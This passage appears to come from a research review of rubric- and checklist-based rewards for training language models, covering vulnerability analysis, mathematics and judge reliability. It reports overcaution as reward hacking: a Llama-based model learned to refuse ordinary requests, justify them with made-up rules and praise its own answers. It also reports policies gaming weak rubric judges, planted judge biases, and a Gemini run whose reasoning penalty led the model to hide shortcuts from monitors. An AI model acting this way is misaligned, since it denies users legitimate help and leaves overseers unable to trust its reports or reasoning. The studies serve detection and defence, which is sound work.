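Because GPT-OSS-120B both supplied the rewards and scored the tests, the trained models might have learned to write analyses that suit this judge. The repeat evaluation with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model of similar size, tests for this.

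| Model | P-Pass@1, GPT-OSS-120B | P-Pass@1, Qwen3.5 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 21.08 | 20.89 | 0.85 |
| VULPO | 22.60 | 22.32 | 0.81 |

If the kappa values cover all the test answers, the judges disagreed on about 7% of decisions for OpenVul (roughly 1,100 of 15,760) and 9% for VULPO. The disagreements nearly cancelled out, so the overall scores hardly changed.

This makes it unlikely that the gains depend on the peculiarities of one judge. Both judges could still make the same errors, because they compared the same analyses with the same records. An incomplete CVE description or a plausible but wrong explanation could mislead them both. GPT-OSS-120B also depends heavily on those records. Without them, it found the recorded cause in only about 26% of vulnerable functions.

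The earlier finding that leading judges often make different mistakes is somewhat reassuring, but training could weaken that protection if it favors wrong explanations that most judges accept. The manual audit of 400 judgments can't show whether this happens because it used outputs from before training. People would need to read a similar sample from the trained models.

### Missing runs and a missing count

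Li and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B in both of their papers, partly because a single run can take several days. Simoni and colleagues trained three other small models, but with a reward that does not grade the cause. A larger model might respond differently to a checklist. The earlier comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen3-4B suggests that a stronger model would probably produce fewer surface matches for the checklist to reinforce. It might also gain less from partial credit.

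Neither paper reports repeated runs with different random seeds. This hardly matters for the collapse under the type reward, because the effect was large and has a clear explanation. Repeated runs would be more useful for checking the gap of one or two points between the checklist reward and the root-cause reward.

VULPO's results by vulnerability type are indirect evidence of better reasoning. Li and colleagues report that its advantage over larger models was clearest for use after free, double free and race conditions. To recognize these, a model usually has to follow how several operations interact. VULPO's model did poorly on improper access control, as did the others. The defect there is often a missing permission check. VULPO's model did well on vulnerabilities fixed after the compared models' training data ended, which makes memorization a less likely explanation, although that test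 had only 31 pairs.

Li and colleagues counted surface matches, meaning answers with the right type but the wrong cause, for the original Qwen3-4B and for DeepSeek-R1, but not for the models they trained. The most useful missing figure is how this count changes with training. The checklist judge already marks type, evidence and explanation separately, so they could count the analyses that pass the first two and fail the third at each stage of training. Repeating the count for training with the root-cause reward would show whether any increase came from the checklist or from reinforcement learning in general.

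## Checklists for reasoning steps in mathematics and other subjects

For mathematics, unlike vulnerability detection, researchers have published how often a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, with and without training on a checklist. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They rewarded one copy only for the right final answer and scored the other on its whole solution.

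### Right answers from wrong steps

The answer-trained copy attempted 170 problems from four benchmarks, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted a list of ways bad reasoning had still led to the right answer. Four PhD students then checked the solutions by hand and sorted the flawed ones into six types.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
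| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts it for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Jumps from confused work to the correct value | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to fit the problem | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

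Miracle steps are the closest counterpart to surface matching, because the model's answer does not depend on its reasoning. In one example, the model solves a wrong equation, gets −827, and writes the correct value, 73, on the next line.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. The researchers suspect that the model partly remembers answers from its original training data, though they describe the link as a correlation.

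Larger models made such errors too. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only through flawed reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 also had flawed reasoning.

### Points for any valid method

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Its instructions ruled out vague terms such as "rigor" and criteria for particular methods. Each criterion had to describe something a grader could observe.

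The prompt illustrates this with a proof that four points form a square. The rubric gives one point for stating a strategy, six for establishing the necessary properties and three for connecting them to the conclusion. A solver may use side lengths, angles or diagonals, but a solution that shows only four equal sides can't get full marks, because a rhombus also has four equal sides. The rubric specifies how much the solver must prove but lets the solver choose the method. By contrast, the checklist from Li and colleagues specifies a particular snippet and trigger.

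The judge, called the Rubric Reward Model, was another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base. It learned from scores that Gemini had given to sample solutions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 1 − |s − t| / 10

where s is the judge's score and t is Gemini's. A hand check of 1,320 Gemini scores found 19 that were too high or too low. During the policy model's training, the judge read the problem, the rubric and the solution, wrote an analysis, and gave a whole number from 0 to 10. This number, divided by 10, was the reward.

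The judge's scores were informative but far from perfect. In a test on solutions with correct answers, 98.2% of those scored 0 had flawed reasoning, but so did 17.6% of those given a perfect 10.

### Fewer miracle steps and more small slips

The rubric score completely replaced the reward for the right answer. Mang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce at least one right answer with sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the likelihood was 26.7% for the answer-trained model and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one. When right answers counted regardless of reasoning, the figures were 57.9% and 83.9%. Allowing 1,024 attempts measures what a model can occasionally do rather than how reliable it is, but the rubric-trained model also did better with fewer attempts and on the other three benchmarks.

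The mix of errors changed as well:

| Type of flawed success | Answer-trained | Rubric-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

The last row is less worrying than it looks, because the rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions, which left more room for harmless slips. In one problem, a point goes through the same three moves six times, and the solver must work out where it started. The answer-trained model counted six moves instead of six rounds, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was right by luck, since every two rounds return the point to its starting place. The rubric-trained model noticed this pattern and used it correctly, then miscalculated a coordinate in an unnecessary check at the end. Both solutions count as flawed successes, even though the rubric-trained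 model's argument was sound.

A comparison with human labels for 859 solutions suggests that Gemini did not favor the model trained on its own standards, even though it wrote the rubrics, supplied the example scores and judged the final results. Gemini accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that humans labeled flawed, and 8 of them came from the answer-trained model. It was stricter than the humans overall and rejected 93 of the 555 solutions they labeled sound.

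A more serious limitation is that the counts by type leave out solutions that got full marks from Gemini under the rubric, so the 71% drop in miracle steps covers only leaps that Gemini could detect with the rubric. The count would also have fallen if the model had learned to write leaps that pass the rubric. The AIME scores do not exclude these solutions, so they are better evidence that the reasoning improved.

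It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's knowledge of mathematics. Because of the cost, Mang and colleagues did not train a model on Gemini's scores without rubrics. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) suggests that criteria need not come from a stronger model. In the paper's experiment, a model proposed its own criteria and improved when trained only on scores against them, with no reward for right answers. Training on random scores brought no improvement.

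### Scoring each step separately

A single score for a whole solution reinforces its good and bad steps equally, even when the score is accurate. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge every step in about 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. In solutions with the right answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with the wrong answer, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were right. The 49.9% figure probably overstates the useful work in failed solutions, because the judge assumed all earlier steps were correct and could count a step as right if it followed properly from an earlier mistake.

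Their alternative assigns each criterion to a step. GPT-5 solves a problem several times, compares its right and wrong solutions, and writes a list of recommended steps, common mistakes and optional insights. The policy model numbers the steps in its solution, and a judge, GPT-OSS-20B, decides which items apply and which step each one concerns. The recommended steps share 0.8 points, the insights share 1 point, and the mistakes share a penalty of 1 point.

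If d is the total for one step, the advantage for every token in that step is

A = A_answer + (d − mean(d)) / std(d)

where A_answer is the usual GRPO advantage, based mainly on the final answer. The mean and standard deviation cover the same-numbered step in the other rollouts as well.

Suppose four rollouts all reach the right answer. Step 2 scores 0.2 points in three of them and −1 in the fourth, where it contains a listed mistake. The answer part is zero for all four. Step 2 gets an advantage of −1.73 in the fourth rollout and +0.58 in the others, and the fourth rollout's other steps keep their own scores.

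Grading each step separately could help with surface matches in vulnerability detection. In the Linux driver example, the judge could give credit for the step that quotes the `devm_kasprintf` call and withhold it for the step that blames the device pointer.

However, the correction is weakest on hard problems. When only one of eight rollouts has the right answer, every step in it gets +2.65 from the answer part, and the step part cannot go below −2.65. A wrong step in that rollout therefore never has a negative advantage, so training does not discourage it. The method also compares steps that have the same number, although step 2 may serve a different purpose in different solutions.

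On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% with step-wise scores, 69.0% with the same rubrics combined into one score, and 67.3% without rubrics. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the averages were 75.8%, 73.1% and 72.3%.

There is less evidence on reasoning itself. Xie and colleagues report that the share of 2025 AIME problems with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) with a single rubric score to 46.7% (14 of 30) with step-wise scores, with one attempt at each problem. This improvement is encouraging but rests on a handful of problems. The number of right answers with a wrong step fell from two to zero, but the untrained model also had none among its four right answers.

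Step-wise scoring also creates new ways to exploit the reward. In one test, the researchers used the raw step scores without comparing them across rollouts. Items that every rollout satisfied still earned credit, and the model began putting all its reasoning into one long step to collect it. Average accuracy fell to 56.8%. Assigning items to steps is harder than deciding whether a solution satisfies them. The judge agreed with human labels on 89.3% of decisions about whether an item applied, but on only 80.7% of step numbers.

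### Checkpoints from a model's own solutions

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built checklists from the policy model's own correct solutions, without using a reference solution or any from a stronger model. The questions were about images, and many involved geometry. A partly trained version of the policy model answered each question eight times. If more than three answers were right, GPT-OSS-120B compared the solutions that led to them and turned the steps they shared into a checklist of three or four items on average. The idea is that a step found in many successful solutions is probably necessary, while one that appears only occasionally may be a mistake or a detour. Since several solutions can also share a mistake, the prompt also includes an instruction to verify every calculation.

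The reward combined answer correctness with the share of checklist items satisfied. The table gives average results on five benchmarks. "Consistent" answers are correct answers that match the conclusion of the model's reasoning.

| Training reward | Right answers | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Answer and a judge's overall score | 53.1% | 49.4% |
| Answer and checklist | 55.3% | 53.2% |

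The checklist greatly reduced cases in which the reasoning led to one answer and the model gave another. Checking for these mismatches is a weaker test than the one Mang and colleagues used, because it can't detect an argument that is wrong but consistent with the answer.

Jia and colleagues criticize an earlier method, R1-VL, whose key steps were often isolated keywords or short phrases. They argue this tends to reduce grading to keyword matching. Their own checklist items are full statements averaging 23 words, and the judge can recognize the same relationship in different notation. In one case, the checklist called two lengths a and b, while the solution defined them in terms of x.

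The method produced checklists for only 67.3% of the training problems. The model rarely or never solved the rest, and these are the problems where GRPO is most likely to reinforce a lucky answer. Missing checklists would be a bigger obstacle in vulnerability detection, where OpenVul's fine-tuned model failed all eight attempts on most test pairs.

### Reasoning that another model can use

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, tested reasoning by its effect. A planner model writes the reasoning, and a second model, the executor, uses it to write the final answer or program. Only the planner learns. Its reward is

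R = 0.5·s + 0.5·q·u

where s is 1 if the executor's result is correct and 0 if not, and q is a quality score from 0 to 1. The uplift u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, measured over three attempts each.

Suppose the executor succeeds in one of three attempts without the plan and in all three with it. If the plan's quality score is 0.9, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.8. The same plan gets 0.5 on a problem that the executor always solves without it. A plausible but misleading plan that lowers the success rate from two in three to zero gets about −0.3.

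The quality score comes from a model trained to distinguish good reasoning from copies with planted errors, such as a missing edge case. The researchers tested each part of the reward with Qwen2.5-7B on four programming benchmarks:

| Planner's reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Correct result only | 52.3% |
| Correct result and quality, without uplift | 51.5% |
| Quality times uplift, without correct result | 52.7% |
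| Full reward | 54.9% |
| Full reward, with a prompted judge for quality | 51.5% |

Adding a quality score without uplift did not help. A plan can read well and still omit what the executor needs. In one example, a program had to check that an entire string consisted of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Weaker plans described the right pattern but did not say that it had to match from the start of the string to the end, so the program also accepted longer strings that contained it.

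Uplift does not seem to be enough either. The prompted judge in the last row, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used the same rubric but gave full marks to 95.5% of 600 logged samples. With q almost always 1, the reward depended almost entirely on the correct result and the uplift, and it did no better than the result-only reward. The gain came from combining uplift with a quality score that distinguished between plans. The full reward also beat the result-only reward for two other models, by about 2 points on programming and 1 to 2 points on mathematics.

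### Matching a reference or accepting any valid path

OpenVul's checklist rewards an analysis for resembling one record of the vulnerability. This makes judging easier, because the judge model mostly compares two pieces of text, but a correct analysis can lose credit if its reasoning differs from the record.

Drawing on several solutions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Xie and colleagues ask in their prompt for key steps from the "standard solution path". One of their examples gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The checklist includes multiplying the equations and expanding the product. A solver could instead find x and y separately and get the right answer, 10, but would miss all three recommended steps.

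The rubrics from Mang and colleagues would accept both methods. But the judge must then decide whether an unfamiliar argument is valid, which requires more knowledge of the subject and increases the risk of accepting a persuasive but wrong argument.

Uplift does not depend on how a plan is worded or whether it follows a preferred route. However, it measures how much the plan helps the executor, which can differ from whether the plan is correct. A capable executor may repair a faulty plan, and a plan may help just by containing the answer. Measuring uplift also requires several extra executor runs for each plan.

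A strong check on the final answer makes any of these checklists safer. *LongTraceRL* (2026), a study of questions about long documents, gives credit for finding key entities only when the final answer is right. Otherwise, a model could raise its score without solving the problem. VULPO's gate works the same way but checks the vulnerability type, which is much easier to guess than an AIME answer (a whole number from 0 to 999).

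### How far the results carry over to code analysis

Some of these experiments involved code, but the models wrote programs rather than explaining defects. Xie and colleagues repeated their comparison on four programming benchmarks. Step-wise scores beat a single rubric score by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Against a reward based only on running tests, they ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. The gains were smaller than in mathematics.

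A judge also has less information in vulnerability detection than in mathematics. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to check a solution. Whether code is safe may depend on facts in another function, and OpenVul's judge is not given even the function under analysis. It could not apply a criterion such as "shows that the pointer can be NULL when the driver uses it", because it could not verify the claim. A path-neutral checklist would require a judge that can read the relevant code.

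A "different path" also means something different for vulnerable code than for mathematics. Two valid solutions to a mathematics problem end in the same answer, but two explanations of a vulnerable function may describe different real defects. A checklist would probably need to name the recorded root cause even if it accepted any relevant line as evidence.

A test of usefulness might best match what programmers want from an analysis. A second model could try to repair the driver using the explanation, and tests could show whether the defect was gone. An explanation that blamed the device pointer would probably lead to a useless repair, even if it quoted the call accurately. But this test requires a working test environment for each vulnerability, and those are scarce.

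## What policy models learn when trained against rubric judges

When no program can test an answer, researchers can still compare the training judge's scores with those of stronger judges not used in training. If only the training judge's scores keep rising, the policy model is probably exploiting that judge's weaknesses. Three groups published such experiments in 2026, covering medicine, science and general instructions, and Google described a related problem in one of its training runs. None of this work tested a vulnerability checklist, but two of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, the model that marks OpenVul's checklists.

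### Counting the credit that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the judge marked as met.

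The researchers trained the model twice in each subject, changing only the judge. They chose the two judges by having several candidates grade the untrained model's answers and comparing those grades with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini became the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. The weak judge is much cheaper to run, which is partly why developers still use models like it.

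The panel also graded the policy model's answers during training, but its grades never affected the reward. Every 25 steps, the researchers took 300 test prompts per subject and looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated how much of this new credit the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

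The measure may undercount reward hacking, because a credit counts as legitimate if even one panel member approves it. But it would be above zero even for a model that learned nothing, because answers vary from one check to the next and a judge that sometimes errs will newly credit a few criteria by mistake. A rise during training is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than a high starting level.

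| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The model trained with the weak judge improved at first, then got worse. In medicine, its average reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. Its score on HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations with physicians' criteria, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, still above where it started. The model trained with the strong judge scored 31.6% at step 450.

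Using a larger policy model did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using policy models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The flat rates for GPT-OSS-120B are encouraging for OpenVul, and they don't show that a fifth of the new credit was undeserved. The researchers also compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using a score out of 100 that weights passes and failures equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, close to the 80.5 and 80.3 for the panel's unanimous verdict, so the panel may be wrong when the two disagree. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

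It is unclear how far these encouraging findings apply to vulnerabilities. GPT-OSS-120B was less reliable on RuVerBench's logic criteria than on its format criteria, and explaining a defect mostly involves logic. The first version of VULPO probably faced a greater risk, because its judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was much more lenient.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 used the judge's and the panel's explanations to describe in one sentence why the judge had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted these descriptions, which fell into three groups of similar size. Each group has a plausible counterpart in the checklist for the Linux driver with the unchecked `devm_kasprintf` call. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

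| Kind of error | Share | What the judge does | Possible example in the driver checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Credits a criterion that has several parts when the answer meets only some of them | Reasoning: gives full credit for the missing check, although the analysis never explains what happens as a result |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Credits something the answer never states | Evidence: gives credit for citing the call, although the analysis mentions only that the driver sets up a name |
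| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea or the right general topic instead of the exact claim | Verdict: accepts "memory error" as a NULL pointer dereference |

A judge can make all three errors on the reasoning check. In about half of the "implicit as explicit" cases, the answer made the main claim but left out the rationale or qualification that the criterion required. In most of the "imprecise verification" cases (21.1% of the total), the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. An analysis that blames the driver's device pointer is on the right topic, since it describes a pointer that may be invalid. A judge that makes this error would give it credit for the explanation as well as for the type and the quotation.

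GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy model seems to have received more of the same kinds of undeserved credit over time, rather than new kinds.

The most common error occurred even though the grading prompt clearly told every judge to fail a criterion with several parts if the answer missed any of them. OpenVul's prompt similarly requires both the root cause and the consequence for full reasoning credit. Its middle option, "partially correct", may prevent some of these mistakes, because the judge doesn't have to choose between full credit and none when an answer gives only half of the explanation.

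### A warning sign in the policy model

It is expensive to have three frontier models grade every criterion throughout a training run. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a measure that needs only the policy model, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy model's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. Then they calculated how probable the same model would find those answers without the rubric:

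gap = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model becomes more likely to write, without help, the kind of answer it writes when it can see the criteria.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, both peaked around the middle of training. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer who watched only that reward would have had no reason to stop training earlier.

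The gap might be harder to interpret for vulnerabilities. A checklist for the driver states the vulnerability's type, line and cause, and a model that can see it will probably repeat all three. A policy model could close part of the gap by learning to name the type and quote the line, without learning to explain the cause. Researchers would need to compare the gap with graded explanations before relying on it.

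### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for problems that would remain even if the judge applied the rubric correctly. On 500 prompts, they compared the untrained model's answers with those of the final model from the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

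The panel's ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics likely explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

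Longer answers contained more claims, including more wrong ones. As the model met more of the inclusion criteria, the number of wrong claims tended to go up, but the proportion did not. The extra errors apparently came mostly from the model saying more.

The instructions for judging without the rubric may have exaggerated the reversal. They told the panel to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes, which closely matches the trained model's faults. Still, each of the three panel members preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of the prompts. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and they present the link between the rubrics' content and the longer answers as a correlation.

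The same comparison makes the HealthBench results less reassuring. HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, and 76.1% of its weight is for including things. The model trained against the strong judge scored much higher on it than the untrained model. But when the panel rated the HealthBench answers without a rubric, the trained model's overall rating was slightly lower, at 4.41 compared with 4.64 for the untrained model.

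A stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall rating. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model overall only 37.6% of the time.

OpenVul's checklist has a similar imbalance. For vulnerable code, all three checks reward the analysis for including something. An analysis loses credit for what it includes mainly when the code is fixed, because the verdict check then penalizes reporting the old vulnerability type. The verdict check has a weight of 0.4 and half the samples are fixed code, so only about a fifth of the total weight penalizes anything an analysis includes.

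No checklist item penalizes false statements elsewhere in the analysis, so a model could list three imaginary defects beside the real one without losing points. OpenVul's main test also ignores extra findings, so it could not detect this kind of padding.

A model has less to gain from writing longer answers, however, when the checklist has only three specific items. The medical rubrics had about 26 criteria per prompt, so an extra paragraph had a fair chance of meeting one of them. An easy way to check whether OpenVul's model pads its reports would be to count the vulnerabilities it reports per function before and after training.

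### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy model starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

R = J + 0.5·b

where J is an ordinary rubric score and b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The policy model receives only the total. The researchers can see both parts, so they know when the bonus starts to drive the reward.

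They planted four biases, one per run, which favored certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular layout. The policy model was Qwen3-4B, the same small model that OpenVul starts from. They tested each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine, for a total of eight runs. The model exploited the bias in six of them. It did not learn to use blessings on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, perhaps because such answers are rare there and the model seldom produced them.

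For each run, Wang and colleagues dated the start of the hacking to the step at which the bonus visibly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also used the first 60 steps, before any hacking, to measure how closely the feature went along with good answers. If p is the share of successful answers that have the feature and q is the share of unsuccessful answers that have it, the odds ratio is

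OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The last column of the table gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
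| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

With no bias planted in the judge, training raised the VerInstruct benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. On VerInstruct, all three hacked models ended below the untrained model. On HealthBench, two of the three improved a little, but less than with an unbiased judge.

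Within each dataset, the model found a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes good answers more common, and the feature with them, so the model receives the bonus early. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when they made the bonus larger or smaller.

If this pattern holds more widely, a policy model would easily discover surface matching, because the right type and line often appear in analyses that also explain the right cause. In the experiment by Pinzger and colleagues, for example, a correctly confirmed line almost always came with an acceptable explanation. Correct analyses would thus make naming the type and quoting the line more common from the start, and a judge that gave too much credit for these would reward them even without the explanation. The bonus in CHERRL is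 artificial, though, whereas a correct type and line are useful to a programmer even when the explanation fails.

Once the model had found a bias, the bias took over faster when the model could easily produce the favored feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the favored words, blessings and self-praise in at least 95% of attempts but the favored layout in only 66%, and the layout spread most slowly. Naming a common vulnerability type is presumably also easy.

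Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for reward hacking. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the two parts of the reward. It compares early and late answers to identify what may have changed, then estimates when the change began. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference point in five of them. Simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. A similar agent could search OpenVul's logs for a rise in analyses that name the right type but not the right cause, and it would have an advantage because the reference items record the cause.

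### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge is harder to exploit if it writes out its reasoning before giving a score, which takes more computation than scoring directly. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons this way, as the standard of correctness and used about 164,000 of its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges. Some of these learned to score directly. Others first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and then practiced predicting its scores. The researchers used the small judges to train policy models on general instructions and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results.

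Every policy model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. The training judge's scores for these models approached the maximum while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for them fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. When the training judge had learned to reason like GPT-OSS-120B, both judges' scores rose.

The small judges' accuracy on fixed answers did not predict this difference. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet policy models hacked the larger one. Reasoning judges that had never seen GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning scored 85.1 and 86.0, and they also failed in training. These results are a reason not to rely on audits of fixed outputs, such as Li and colleagues' check of 400 judgments.

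Giving the judge rubrics did not stop policy models from hacking it either. Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write a rubric for each instruction and gave it to the 14-billion-parameter judge, both during the judge's own training and while it trained the policy model. The judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the hacking continued. These rubrics were based on the instruction alone, whereas a vulnerability checklist is based on a documented answer, which gives the judge something more definite to check.

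The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Of three judges built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, one wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per answer, another about 200, and the third about 980. Hacking was worst with the 43-token judge, and the policy models did best when trained against the 980-token judge.

However, when the researchers read the highest-scoring answers, they found that this apparent success was reward hacking too. A policy model built on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusals with made-up rules, and add text vouching for the quality of its own response. All of the roughly 100 outputs they read used this strategy. It took hold only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, when the scores suddenly began to climb faster. GPT-OSS-120B kept rewarding these answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the strategy.

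The model's answers also misled other judges. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90% of the time. This ranked the eight-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the model scored only 39%. The policy models built on Qwen did worse on Arena-Hard.

This weakens one of the main reassurances about OpenVul. Li and colleagues showed that a judge from another developer gave their trained models nearly the same scores as GPT-OSS-120B did. But answers from Liu and colleagues' model misled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, even though the model had never trained directly against either.

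OpenVul's models may be less likely to have learned such tricks. The judge compares each analysis with a recorded cause, so text that only claims the analysis is correct should earn nothing. Fixed labels at the end of the output restrict what the model can write. OpenVul's training was also probably much shorter. Liu and colleagues' longest runs used about 3,800 GPU-hours for the policy model alone, about ten times the 384 that Li and colleagues report for GRPO, although the two projects may have used different hardware.

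### Pressure on the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before their final answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. This works only if the model has no incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

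Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

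If shortcuts increased in proportion to those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts, even though the total had risen.

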